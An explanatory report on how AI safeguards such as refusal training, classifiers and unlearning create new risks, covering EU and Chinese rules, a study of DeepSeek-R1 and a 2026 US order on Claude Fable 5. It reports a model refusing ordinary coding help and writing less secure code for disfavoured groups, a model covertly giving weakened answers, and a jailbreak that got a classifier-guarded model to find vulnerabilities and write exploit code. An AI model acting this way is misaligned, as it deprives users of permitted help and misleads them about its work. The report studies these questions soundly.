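# When Required AI Safeguards Create New Risks: Forced Refusals, Unlearning and Capability Removal

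## What a risk-risk tradeoff is and how AI systems are made to refuse or forget

A risk-risk tradeoff arises when a measure that reduces one danger creates or worsens another. Treating children's pyjamas with Tris, a flame retardant, protected children from fire but raised their risk of certain cancers. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) cites this among many such cases in American health and safety regulation. Safeguards on AI systems now raise the same problem. Companies train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, remove knowledge from them or take them out of service, sometimes because a government requires it and sometimes on their own initiative. A chatbot that will not explain how a piece of malware works denies that help to criminals, but also to a hospital technician whose network the malware has just infected.

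The vocabulary for such cases comes from Graham and Wiener's book *Risk versus Risk* (1995), which proposed a method called risk tradeoff analysis. The *target risk* is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and the *countervailing risk* is the chance that the measure itself causes a bad outcome. For the chatbot, the target risk is the criminal's next attack and the countervailing risk is a longer outage at the hospital. Rascoff and Revesz objected that the method covered only bad side effects. They added the term *ancillary benefit* for a reduction in some other risk that accompanies the reduction in the target risk. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to clean the air, also cut deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. Similarly, an AI company that screens conversations for questions about weapons may discover a fraud ring.

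A countervailing risk is different from an ordinary cost. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998; "iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment) illustrates the difference with a morning shower. The shower takes hot water and time, which are costs, but only the danger of slipping in the tub is a countervailing risk, and it would remain even if the water were free. Rascoff and Revesz also count the ill health that follows when a costly rule makes people poorer. Wiener's narrower distinction is easier to apply to AI safeguards. The extra computing that a filter uses is a cost, while the harm that may follow when the filter turns away a doctor is a countervailing risk.

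Wiener also warns against reading a long list of tradeoffs as a case against regulation. He thought it "almost sure" that the previous three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm overall, and he wrote that each of his own examples needs empirical study and that some are no doubt exaggerated. The same caution applies to AI, because it is easy to tell a plausible story about a safeguard that backfires, and often nobody has measured the effect.

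### Four types of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs by whether the new risk is the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The AI cases that follow are invented, one for each of the four combinations.

In a *risk offset*, the same people face more of the same danger. For example, a hospital's AI supplier blocks all questions about hacking to protect the hospital from intruders, but the hospital's staff then can't get help fixing the security flaw an intruder uses. In a *risk substitution*, the same people face a different danger. A chatbot that demands proof of identity before discussing drugs shields young users from bad advice but exposes them to the theft of their identity documents. A *risk transfer* moves the original danger to other people. If a developer offers its best bug-finding model only to large banks, criminals who find the banks better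 defended may turn to small firms that have no access to the model. In a *risk transformation*, different people face a different danger. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons may also stop a vaccine researcher, which lowers the public's risk of an attack but raises some patients' risk of an ordinary disease.

Risk substitution is easily confused with plain *substitution*, which means that users or attackers move to another system when someone restricts the first. If every attacker moves to an equally good system, the safeguard does not reduce risk. In an example from Rascoff and Revesz, a ban on cyclamates, artificial sweeteners suspected of causing cancer, led consumers to switch to saccharin, which research then linked to cancer as well.

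The two questions also help predict which side effects people will overlook. Rascoff and Revesz point out that an agency with a narrow brief tends to miss harms of a different kind from the one it exists to fight. A harm that falls on different people raises an issue of fairness as well as size. Wiener mostly blames fragmentation, in which one body's attempt to reduce a target risk creates a countervailing risk that another body is responsible for. The same could happen at an AI company, where the safety team counts the attacks it stops but may never hear from the hospital.

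Reducing one risk does not always increase the other. Graham and Wiener borrowed from economics the idea of a frontier, a curve that joins the best available combinations of protection against the target risk and protection against the countervailing risk. For example, an airbag may save adults but kill some children. A car maker that reduces the airbag's power moves along the curve, because fewer children die but fewer adults survive. A "smart" airbag that protects both groups better moves the whole curve outward, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" outcome. An AI developer moves along the curve by making a filter stricter or looser. *Verified access*, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, is an attempt to move the curve outward.

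### Five ways to restrict an AI system

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then trains it further to answer people usefully, and finally runs it on servers to respond to users' requests. The developer can add restrictions at each stage.

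**Refusal training** belongs to the second stage. The developer collects requests, marks the ones that the model should decline, and adjusts the parameters until the model is likely to refuse those requests and similar ones. Because refusal extends to similar requests, the model may also refuse a harmless question that shares vocabulary with a harmful one, an error known as *over-refusal*. The training also leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so users can still extract it with a *jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block. To undo refusal training, the developer has to retrain the model or return to a saved earlier version. Outsiders can do the same to an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

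A **safeguard classifier** is a separate model that reads the user's request, or the answer as it is generated, and scores it for danger. The system blocks whatever scores above a threshold the developer has chosen. The classifier doesn't change the main model, so the developer can correct mistakes relatively easily by moving the threshold or switching the classifier off, without retraining the model. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifier out. The classifier's typical error is the *false positive*, a harmless request that it flags as harmful, and a stricter threshold produces more of them.

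**Fallback** uses the same score to send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so a false positive gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than none. The measure acts on the routing between models and is as quick to reverse as a classifier. Its own risk is that, unless the company announces the switch, the user may mistake the weaker model's answer for the best one available.

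**Unlearning and data filtering** limit what the model knows. With data filtering, the developer leaves selected material out of the first stage of training, so the model never learns it. With unlearning, the developer changes the parameters of a finished model to remove certain knowledge or abilities, usually by training it further against the unwanted answers. The effects of both methods remain when someone downloads the model, which makes them especially attractive for open-weight releases. They are also the hardest safeguards to reverse, since restoring the missing knowledge requires more training and, in the worst case, a new model. Their side effects are harder to see, too. Much of the knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves both protective and harmful purposes. For example, a poisoner and an emergency physician can both use information about how a toxin acts on the body. If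 that information is removed, the physician gets a vaguer answer, with no refusal message or log entry to show that anything went wrong.

**Withdrawal** removes a whole model or one of its functions, such as editing photographs of people. It cuts off access for all users alike. A company that runs the model on its own servers can quickly restore what it withdrew, although customers may have left in the meantime. Withdrawing an open-weight model accomplishes little once copies are in circulation.

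Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, observe that legal interventions are blunter the further upstream they apply in the chain from chip maker to end user. Something similar is true of these five measures. A classifier can distinguish between two requests that differ by a sentence, whereas someone filtering training data must decide whether to keep a whole document before any user has asked a question. Filtering has the advantage that it still works after someone downloads the model.

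### Laws, orders, pressure and company policy

An AI system may refuse a request because of a government requirement or because of its developer's own policy. In this report, a *mandate* is a safety measure that a law, a regulator or a government order requires. Most restrictions on AI systems are not mandates. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Several chose to release new models with additional safeguards that year, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers set these policies themselves and could revise them.

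The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate certain sexual material from 2 December 2026. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, made without the person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule by putting a system on the market for this purpose, such as a nudification app. A provider of a general image generator also breaks it if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, available without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. An organisation that only uses an AI system is liable only if it uses the system to make such material.

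The regulation's recitals, the introductory notes that guide its interpretation, list measures that could count as safeguards, including refusal training, data cleaning, guardrails on prompts, and content classification and filtering. The law therefore sets the required result and lets the provider choose the mechanism. If a provider chooses a crude filter that blocks lawful pictures, the ban and the provider's choice have both contributed to the harm, so the legislators are not solely responsible for it.

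Lawmakers tried to limit the countervailing risks in advance. The ban on intimate imagery does not cover cartoonish depictions, images made with consent, or edits that leave the exposure and the sexual content unchanged. The recitals allow for medical simulations with the patient's consent and, exceptionally, for diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. Where national law provides a defence, investigators and people testing whether a system complies may generate abuse material as part of their work. These exemptions define what is lawful, but they do not enable a classifier to tell a medical image from an abusive one. The two new prohibitions also penalise providers for blocking too little but not for blocking too much, so a cautious provider will probably block some lawful images, though nobody yet knows how many.

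The ban also gives an idea of how fast legislation moves. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, traces it to the negotiating position that the Council, which represents the member states, took in March 2026. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban, and the Parliament added an equivalent one of its own. The final text dates from 8 July, four months after the Council took its position. That is fast for European law but much slower than changing a threshold, and correcting a mistake in the text would take another amendment.

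A *government order*, unlike a law, addresses a particular company or system, as the 2026 US order against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 did. *Regulatory pressure* is vaguer. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the European Commission, two British regulators (the ICO for data protection and Ofcom for communications) and the Irish data protection authority each opened formal investigations related to AI-generated sexualised images. A company under investigation may well tighten its filters before any regulator reaches a decision. No one has ordered the change, but it is hardly voluntary, and an outsider usually cannot tell how much of it the pressure caused.

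### How researchers measure over-refusal

Curl and Rozenshtein warn that excessive content restrictions or unclear liability could make models overly cautious, so that they avoid complex or sensitive topics and become less useful for teaching and research. Researchers can test whether a given model has this fault.

XSTest, a benchmark that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to measure over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts use alarming words innocently, as in a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The tester sends every prompt to the model and sorts the replies into answers, full refusals and partial refusals. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that the model refuses. The benchmark includes unsafe prompts because a model that answered everything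 would otherwise get a perfect score. Curl and Rozenshtein cite its finding that language models sometimes refused "clearly safe prompts" that merely mentioned a sensitive subject.

A test of this design is good for comparing models but poor for estimating how many people a safeguard turns away. It uses prompts chosen because they are likely to cause a mistaken refusal, so a 10% refusal rate on the test does not mean that the model refuses a tenth of its users. Published prompts also stop being useful for testing once developers train on them. The test also gives every refusal equal weight, whether the prompt is a pun or a question about a drug overdose.

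The alternative is to measure refusals in real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic did this for classifiers that screen both the requests to a model and its answers. They reported that the classifiers raised refusals in production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without access to the traffic. If the refusal figure is accurate, the classifiers add 38,000 refusals for every ten million requests. If dangerous requests are rare, nearly all of those refusals go to people who asked for nothing dangerous.

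### When a good classifier blocks mostly harmless requests

In a hypothetical example, a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 990 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones, and lets 10 harmful requests through. Only about one in 52 blocked requests is harmful, even though the classifier's error rates are low, because harmful requests are so rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

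Whether the safeguard is worth having depends on what each kind of block is worth. Wiener's advice for such cases is to tolerate some countervailing risk and to maximise the difference between the target risk that a measure removes and the countervailing risk that it induces. For a classifier, that difference is

**net reduction in risk = B(1 − s)h − F·l**

where B is the number of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, s the share of those requesters who switch to another system and do the same harm there, h the average harm that a harmful request would have led to, F the number of harmless requests that it blocks, and l the average loss from each of those blocks. The first term is the target risk actually removed. The second is the countervailing risk.

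Suppose that half of the blocked attackers switch, so that s = 0.5. The first term becomes 990 × 0.5 × h, or 495h, and the second is 49,995l. The safeguard therefore lowers total risk only if h is more than about 101 times l. Some harmful requests could do enough damage to meet this threshold, but that is not guaranteed. If one harmful request in 10,000 leads to a loss of $1 million and the others lead to nothing, h is $100. If a wrongly blocked user loses a dollar's worth of time on average, h is only 100 times l, and the safeguard makes matters very slightly worse. If the loss is $2 million instead, h is 200 times l, and the safeguard is clearly worthwhile.

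The break-even ratio responds very unevenly to changes in the assumptions:

| Change to the example | h must exceed l by a factor of |
|---|---|
| None | 101.0 |
| Classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests instead of 99% | 100.1 |
| Classifier flags 0.1% of harmless requests instead of 0.5% | 20.2 |
| No blocked attacker switches | 50.5 |
| 90% of blocked attackers switch | 505.0 |
| 100 harmful requests instead of 1,000 | 1,010.1 |

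Raising the catch rate hardly changes the result, because it is already 99%. Reducing false positives helps in direct proportion to the reduction. Substitution can make the balance unfavourable however good the classifier is, and a developer can't control what other systems offer. Fallback leaves F unchanged but lowers l, because the user still gets some kind of answer. Verified access removes from F the people a block would harm most, provided they enrolled before they needed help.

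The formula omits several things that could reverse its result. It treats h as an average, which is misleading when a few catastrophic cases cause nearly all the harm. If one request in a billion would contribute to a pandemic, that request dominates h, but no sample of ordinary traffic will contain it, so the estimate has to rely on judgment. Many people would also accept a worse average outcome to make a catastrophe less likely, and a simple sum does not account for that preference.

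B also leaves out deterrence. It counts only the harmful requests that people send, but a well-known safeguard may discourage some people from trying, and that benefit goes unrecorded. Refusals can also do unrecorded harm, because F does not count the questions that a nurse or a security researcher stops asking after repeated refusals.

Finally, the sum doesn't reflect how losses are distributed among users. Fifty thousand blocks spread evenly over millions of users are a nuisance. The same number concentrated on a few thousand toxicologists, sex educators and network defenders, whose ordinary work uses the vocabulary that classifiers flag, could make a system useless to them. The formula gives the same result in both cases if the average loss is the same.

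## China's numerical test for refusals

Unlike the European Union's ban on AI-generated sexual images, China's guidance for chatbots sets limits on refusing too much as well as too little. Before a model goes public, it should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it shouldn't answer and at most 5% of the ones it should.

The legal duty behind these figures comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven agencies signed the measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that companies or universities develop but do not offer to the public. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, and respect privacy and well-being. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating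 it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report to the authorities.

Some services must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. The draft measures required this of every service offered to the public, but the final text requires it only of those with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that the narrower wording still covers typical chatbots and image generators. Bit Wise, the pseudonymous analyst who wrote it, interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process in 2024.

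The refusal rates appear in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), not in the measures themselves. This technical document, also known as TC260-003, comes from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It tells providers to assess their models against its requirements and submit the results when they file. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, later took over most of its content. The standard, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

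### Two banks of questions

Both documents require a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. To check this, the provider builds two banks of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 500 | 500 |
| Minimum coverage | 17 political and discrimination risks, 20 questions on each | 13 subjects, 20 questions on each |
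| Random sample for the test | At least 300 | At least 300 |
| Pass mark | At least 95% refused (285 of 300) | At most 5% refused (15 of 300) |

Nine of the 13 subjects in the second bank concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs". The other four are gender, age, occupation and health. These subjects are close to the topics of the first bank, much as XSTest's safe prompts resemble its unsafe ones. For example, a call for Tibetan independence would presumably belong in the first bank and a question about Tibet's rivers in the second. A model that refuses every prompt about Tibet would do well on the first bank but badly on the second.

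A separate test checks the answers the model gives when it doesn't refuse. It uses a third bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks the standard lists.

A sample of 300 gives only a rough measurement. A model that would wrongly refuse 7% of the questions in a very large second bank should fail, but it has about a one in ten chance of passing on any one sample of 300. A provider that runs its own test can also draw another sample.

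### Who runs the test, and what happens after a failure

The provider tests its own model or hires an outside agency. If it runs the test itself, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal side must all sign the report. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody hired an agency to run the test, according to its explainer on the 2024 draft of the standard, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. But by late 2025, specialised agencies were helping companies prepare for the test, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by 9to5Mac (2025).

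Missing a threshold does not automatically keep a model offline. Under TC260-003, a provider that fails a requirement must explain why, and can either offer proof that a different measure achieves the same effect or set out how it will comply later. The assessment report then records that the model "partially" meets the requirements.

The company then faces a harder test, in which it gives the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, accounts on the unreleased model, and officials or their contractors question it. Bit Wise found that this can take several rounds of retraining. No company formally fails. If the model does not satisfy the regulator, the company adjusts it and tries again, though some may be stuck in that cycle for a long time. The regulator publishes only the models that pass, and had listed 190 by August 2024. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*,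 a guide from a firm that sells help with filing, puts the official count at 988 services by 30 June 2026.

The thresholds have less legal force than the measures. Bit Wise describes the draft as a "recommended standard", which is not binding but may become so in practice. The 95% and 5% limits are in the main text of the 2024 document. The national standard moved them to an appendix marked "for reference" and kept the 90% requirement for safe answers in the main text. The appendix still counts a model's output safety as non-compliant if it misses any one of these figures.

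Scholars disagree about how strict the system is. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who says firms merely register their assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who says regulators withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The lawyers' accounts of repeated official testing support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. The assessment and the filing are therefore mandatory. The two percentages are officially only a recommended way to show compliance, but a company that ignores them may never be able to release its product.

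Regulators enforce the filing duty. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025, describes a national campaign that began by targeting unfiled models, and finds that local penalties mostly concerned content safety and filing.

### What the second threshold adds

The 5% limit prevents a model from passing the safety test the easiest way, by refusing anything that looks sensitive. With only the first bank, a model that refused every question would score 100%. Adding the second bank forces the developer to build a model that can tell the two kinds of question apart. A regulator could use the same design for malware or toxicology by changing the questions.

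However, the test limits refusals only on the 13 subjects in the second bank. These do not include programming, chemistry or emergency medicine, so a chatbot could refuse to answer every nurse who asked about an overdose and still pass. Developers of specialised models may also move subjects outside their model's field from the second bank to the first, which contains questions the model should refuse.

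The score also does not measure how many ordinary users the model refuses, as with XSTest. The refusal rate could be well above 5% among people whose work involves a subject that the question bank omits.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. A model can satisfy both thresholds by repeating the official account of a disputed event, which may be what the regulator wants. The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reports that the CAC set the 5% limit to stop chatbots from evading all political topics. If so, the limit reduces over-refusal and gets chatbots to deliver approved answers. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, an academic comparison of Chinese and Western chatbots, warns that redirecting a question or framing the answer selectively can mislead users, just as a refusal can.

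Because developers write the questions, they can also train their models to pass without improving them elsewhere. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ in kind from the old ones. Bit Wise points out that the test also doesn't include jailbreak attempts. However, providers must separately monitor what users type, and in practice chatbots often close a conversation after a refusal.

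Local practice may weaken the balance further. Provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a company that sells compliance services. Bit Wise reports that it advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97% on the first bank and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions, instead of 2,000, for the third. If regulators raise the first threshold without lowering the second, developers will have a reason to make their models refuse more.

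### Political control and protection from harm

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations, seven the rights of other people, and two the reliability of services such as medical information. The first group covers subversion of state power and harm to the national image, but also the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which many Western developers block too.

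The Carnegie Endowment (2023) says information control is a central goal of China's main AI regulations, but notes that they also protect workers from algorithmic scheduling and require labels on synthetic media. The refusal test reflects information control more than the other goals, since its first bank has to cover only the values and discrimination groups. A 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

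Severe physical dangers receive less attention. TC260-003 told providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these capabilities. The draft national standard dropped that instruction, and the final version's list of risks has no separate entry for biological or chemical weapons. A careful developer might include questions about nerve agents under terrorism, but it could meet the minimum without them.

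The risk-risk question has to be answered separately for each of the test's two aims. A chatbot that refuses to write propaganda for a terrorist group may protect potential victims, while one that refuses to discuss the suppression of a protest shields the government from criticism and deprives the user of information. A 95% score combines both kinds of refusal and does not measure how many attacks were prevented or how much knowledge was withheld. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Chinese officials also hesitate to regulate too heavily in case China falls into the second tier of AI powers.

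Outside tests suggest that political refusals have become more common in some models. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* compares DeepSeek models' answers to 50 questions about subjects sensitive in China, using data from SpeechMap, a project that measures what chatbots will discuss. In Chinese, the V3 model gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, the R1 model of January 2025 to 30%, and the R1 update of May 2025 to 2%. The China Media Project suspects that DeepSeek's success brought closer government involvement. The timing fits, but the scores don't show whether officials demanded the change or the company made it out of caution.

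The effect also reaches users outside China. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a press-freedom investigation, put questions in simplified Chinese to three Chinese chatbots from accounts whose location was set to New York. All three followed the official line on China's political system. The investigation comes from an advocacy source and the SpeechMap set is small, so both are better evidence that such refusals occur than of how often ordinary users encounter them.

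### Insecure code for Tibetans and Uyghurs

Users can tell when a model refuses to answer, but security flaws in the code it writes are harder to notice. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs with more security flaws when the instructions mentioned groups or places that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company.

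The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, they told the model whom it was writing code for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They used 121 versions of this instruction and sent each combination of task and instruction five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. None of the added details were relevant to the task. They ran the downloaded version of R1, without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so any change in behaviour had to come from the model's parameters.

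A second language model scored every program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator scored 85 of the responses to check the model and found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

When the prompt had no added details, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases, slightly above the 16% that Cyber Daily gives for a Western competitor. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the published figures work out to about 43%. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal.

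In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no working login check, so anyone could open that page and read the users' data. Each time the researchers repeated the request, the website had severe flaws. For comparison, they also requested websites for a football fan club, which had much milder flaws.

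CrowdStrike compared R1 with two unnamed open-weight Western models and with a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training an existing model on R1's answers. The smaller model often showed even stronger biases than R1.

The 45% refusal rate is too high to be due to chance, but the Tibet figure is weaker evidence. Each version of the instruction produced 250 responses, so the rise from 19% to 27.2% amounts to about 20 extra flawed programs. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, chance alone would make about six look significant at the usual 5% level. CrowdStrike says several results were statistically significant but doesn't explain in its text how it allowed for so many comparisons. It also compares the Tibet figure with the figure for prompts that had no added details. A comparison with prompts about an industrial control system in another country would better show how much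 of the rise is due to Tibet.

The automatic judge adds further doubt. Random scoring errors would tend to hide a real difference, but if the judge itself reacted to the word "Tibet" in a program's comments, its scores could show a difference where none exists.

### Did the rules cause the flaws?

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause, but it thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write bad code. It hypothesises that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Interim Measures, and that R1 learned from this to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative and behaved worse whenever they appeared. This is possible, because other research has found that narrow training can change a model's wider behaviour.

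DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, three months before the government issued the national standard and ten months before it took effect, so the final standard cannot have caused the flaws. The Interim Measures and TC260-003 were already in place, but neither calls for refusing programming help because of who wants it. TC260-003 directed providers to answer every question that was not obviously extreme or an attempt to draw out illegal content. The refusals for the Falun Gong look like over-refusal under that rule, but a test bank about Chinese culture and geography would not detect them.

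Several other causes could produce the same results. DeepSeek may have imposed stricter political training than the rules required, which would make the company partly responsible. The results could also come from the first stage of training, if the text that mentions Tibet or the Uyghurs contains little good code or is unusually hostile. Chinese rules might contribute to that too, since they require providers to filter their training data. Or R1 may write worse code when an instruction contains any unusual detail, political or not. The smaller model's behaviour suggests that the bias can spread through R1's answers, but it does not show how R1 acquired it.

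CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells protection against insecure software and advertises its products on the page that presents the study. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes independent replication more valuable. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, and Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025) both rely on CrowdStrike's experiment, so neither independently confirms it.

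Anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and try the published trigger words, although CrowdStrike's post does not include the 50 tasks. A more informative experiment would train two copies of the same base model, one with the political material and one without, and compare the code they write. If the copy with political training wrote less secure code for Tibetan users, the training would be the likely cause. Investigators would still need DeepSeek's internal records to learn whether the government had required that training.

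## The 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5

The government's decisions are easier to distinguish from the company's with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 than with DeepSeek-R1, where outsiders can only guess how much of the model's behaviour the Chinese government required. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to it without a licence. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone and restored it on 1 July with a stricter safeguard classifier.

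### The safeguards at launch

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to the partners of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* puts the number of partners at roughly 200, in more than 15 countries. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a competitor on its answers. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

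Anthropic chose these measures itself, knowing they were too strict. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, called the settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and expected some legitimate security work to go to Opus 4.8.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifier should and shouldn't block. It should always block requests for things like ransomware. It should also block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Professionals do both every day, but Anthropic can't yet check who is asking. Searching for flaws that other models can also find is lower risk, and the classifier allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. Debugging, log analysis and incident response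 count as harmless. Investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to do incident response.

Anthropic still expects the classifier to block some harmless requests, because it builds in what it calls a safety margin, which lets a request pass only if it looks very clearly safe. The margin also makes jailbreaks less effective, since a weak one may unlock only harmless tasks. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

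### Invisible and visible safeguards

Anthropic at first did not tell users when Claude Fable 5 limited its help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The model would still answer these requests, but deliberately less well. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the paragraph about this limit in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic.

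Critics objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". A researcher who isn't told that an answer has been weakened may build an experiment on it and blame the idea when the experiment fails, whereas after a refusal they could look for help elsewhere.

Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. It also warned that users might see more false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. When a safeguard is visible, people can keep rewording a request until the fallback notice disappears. The classifier has to withstand this probing, so its developer has to make it flag a wider range of requests. When the safeguard is invisible,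 people get an answer either way and can't easily tell whether the rewording worked, so the developer can flag a narrower range.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Anthropic gave no false-positive rates from before and after the change, so the increase was a forecast that nobody outside the company can check. Secrecy would also have lost some of its value over time, because a determined user could compare Fable's answers with another model's. An invisible safeguard may flag fewer harmless requests, but each mistake probably does more harm, since the user doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

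### The directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to the Mythos or Fable models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, but he cited laws covering civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use.

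The directive banned foreign access but, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, did not itself require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off all users to comply, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had no obvious alternative that evening.

The legal basis was new. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over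 remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later defended the letter before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that no other department had to approve the letter and that no interagency review took place.

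### Could other models find the same flaws?

Because Lutnick gave no reason, the public account of the government's concern comes mostly from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the company's major investors. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its classifier should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

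The government presumably feared that the trick would give access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic describes that model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A foreign intelligence service with such a tool could search the software of banks or power companies for unfixed flaws.

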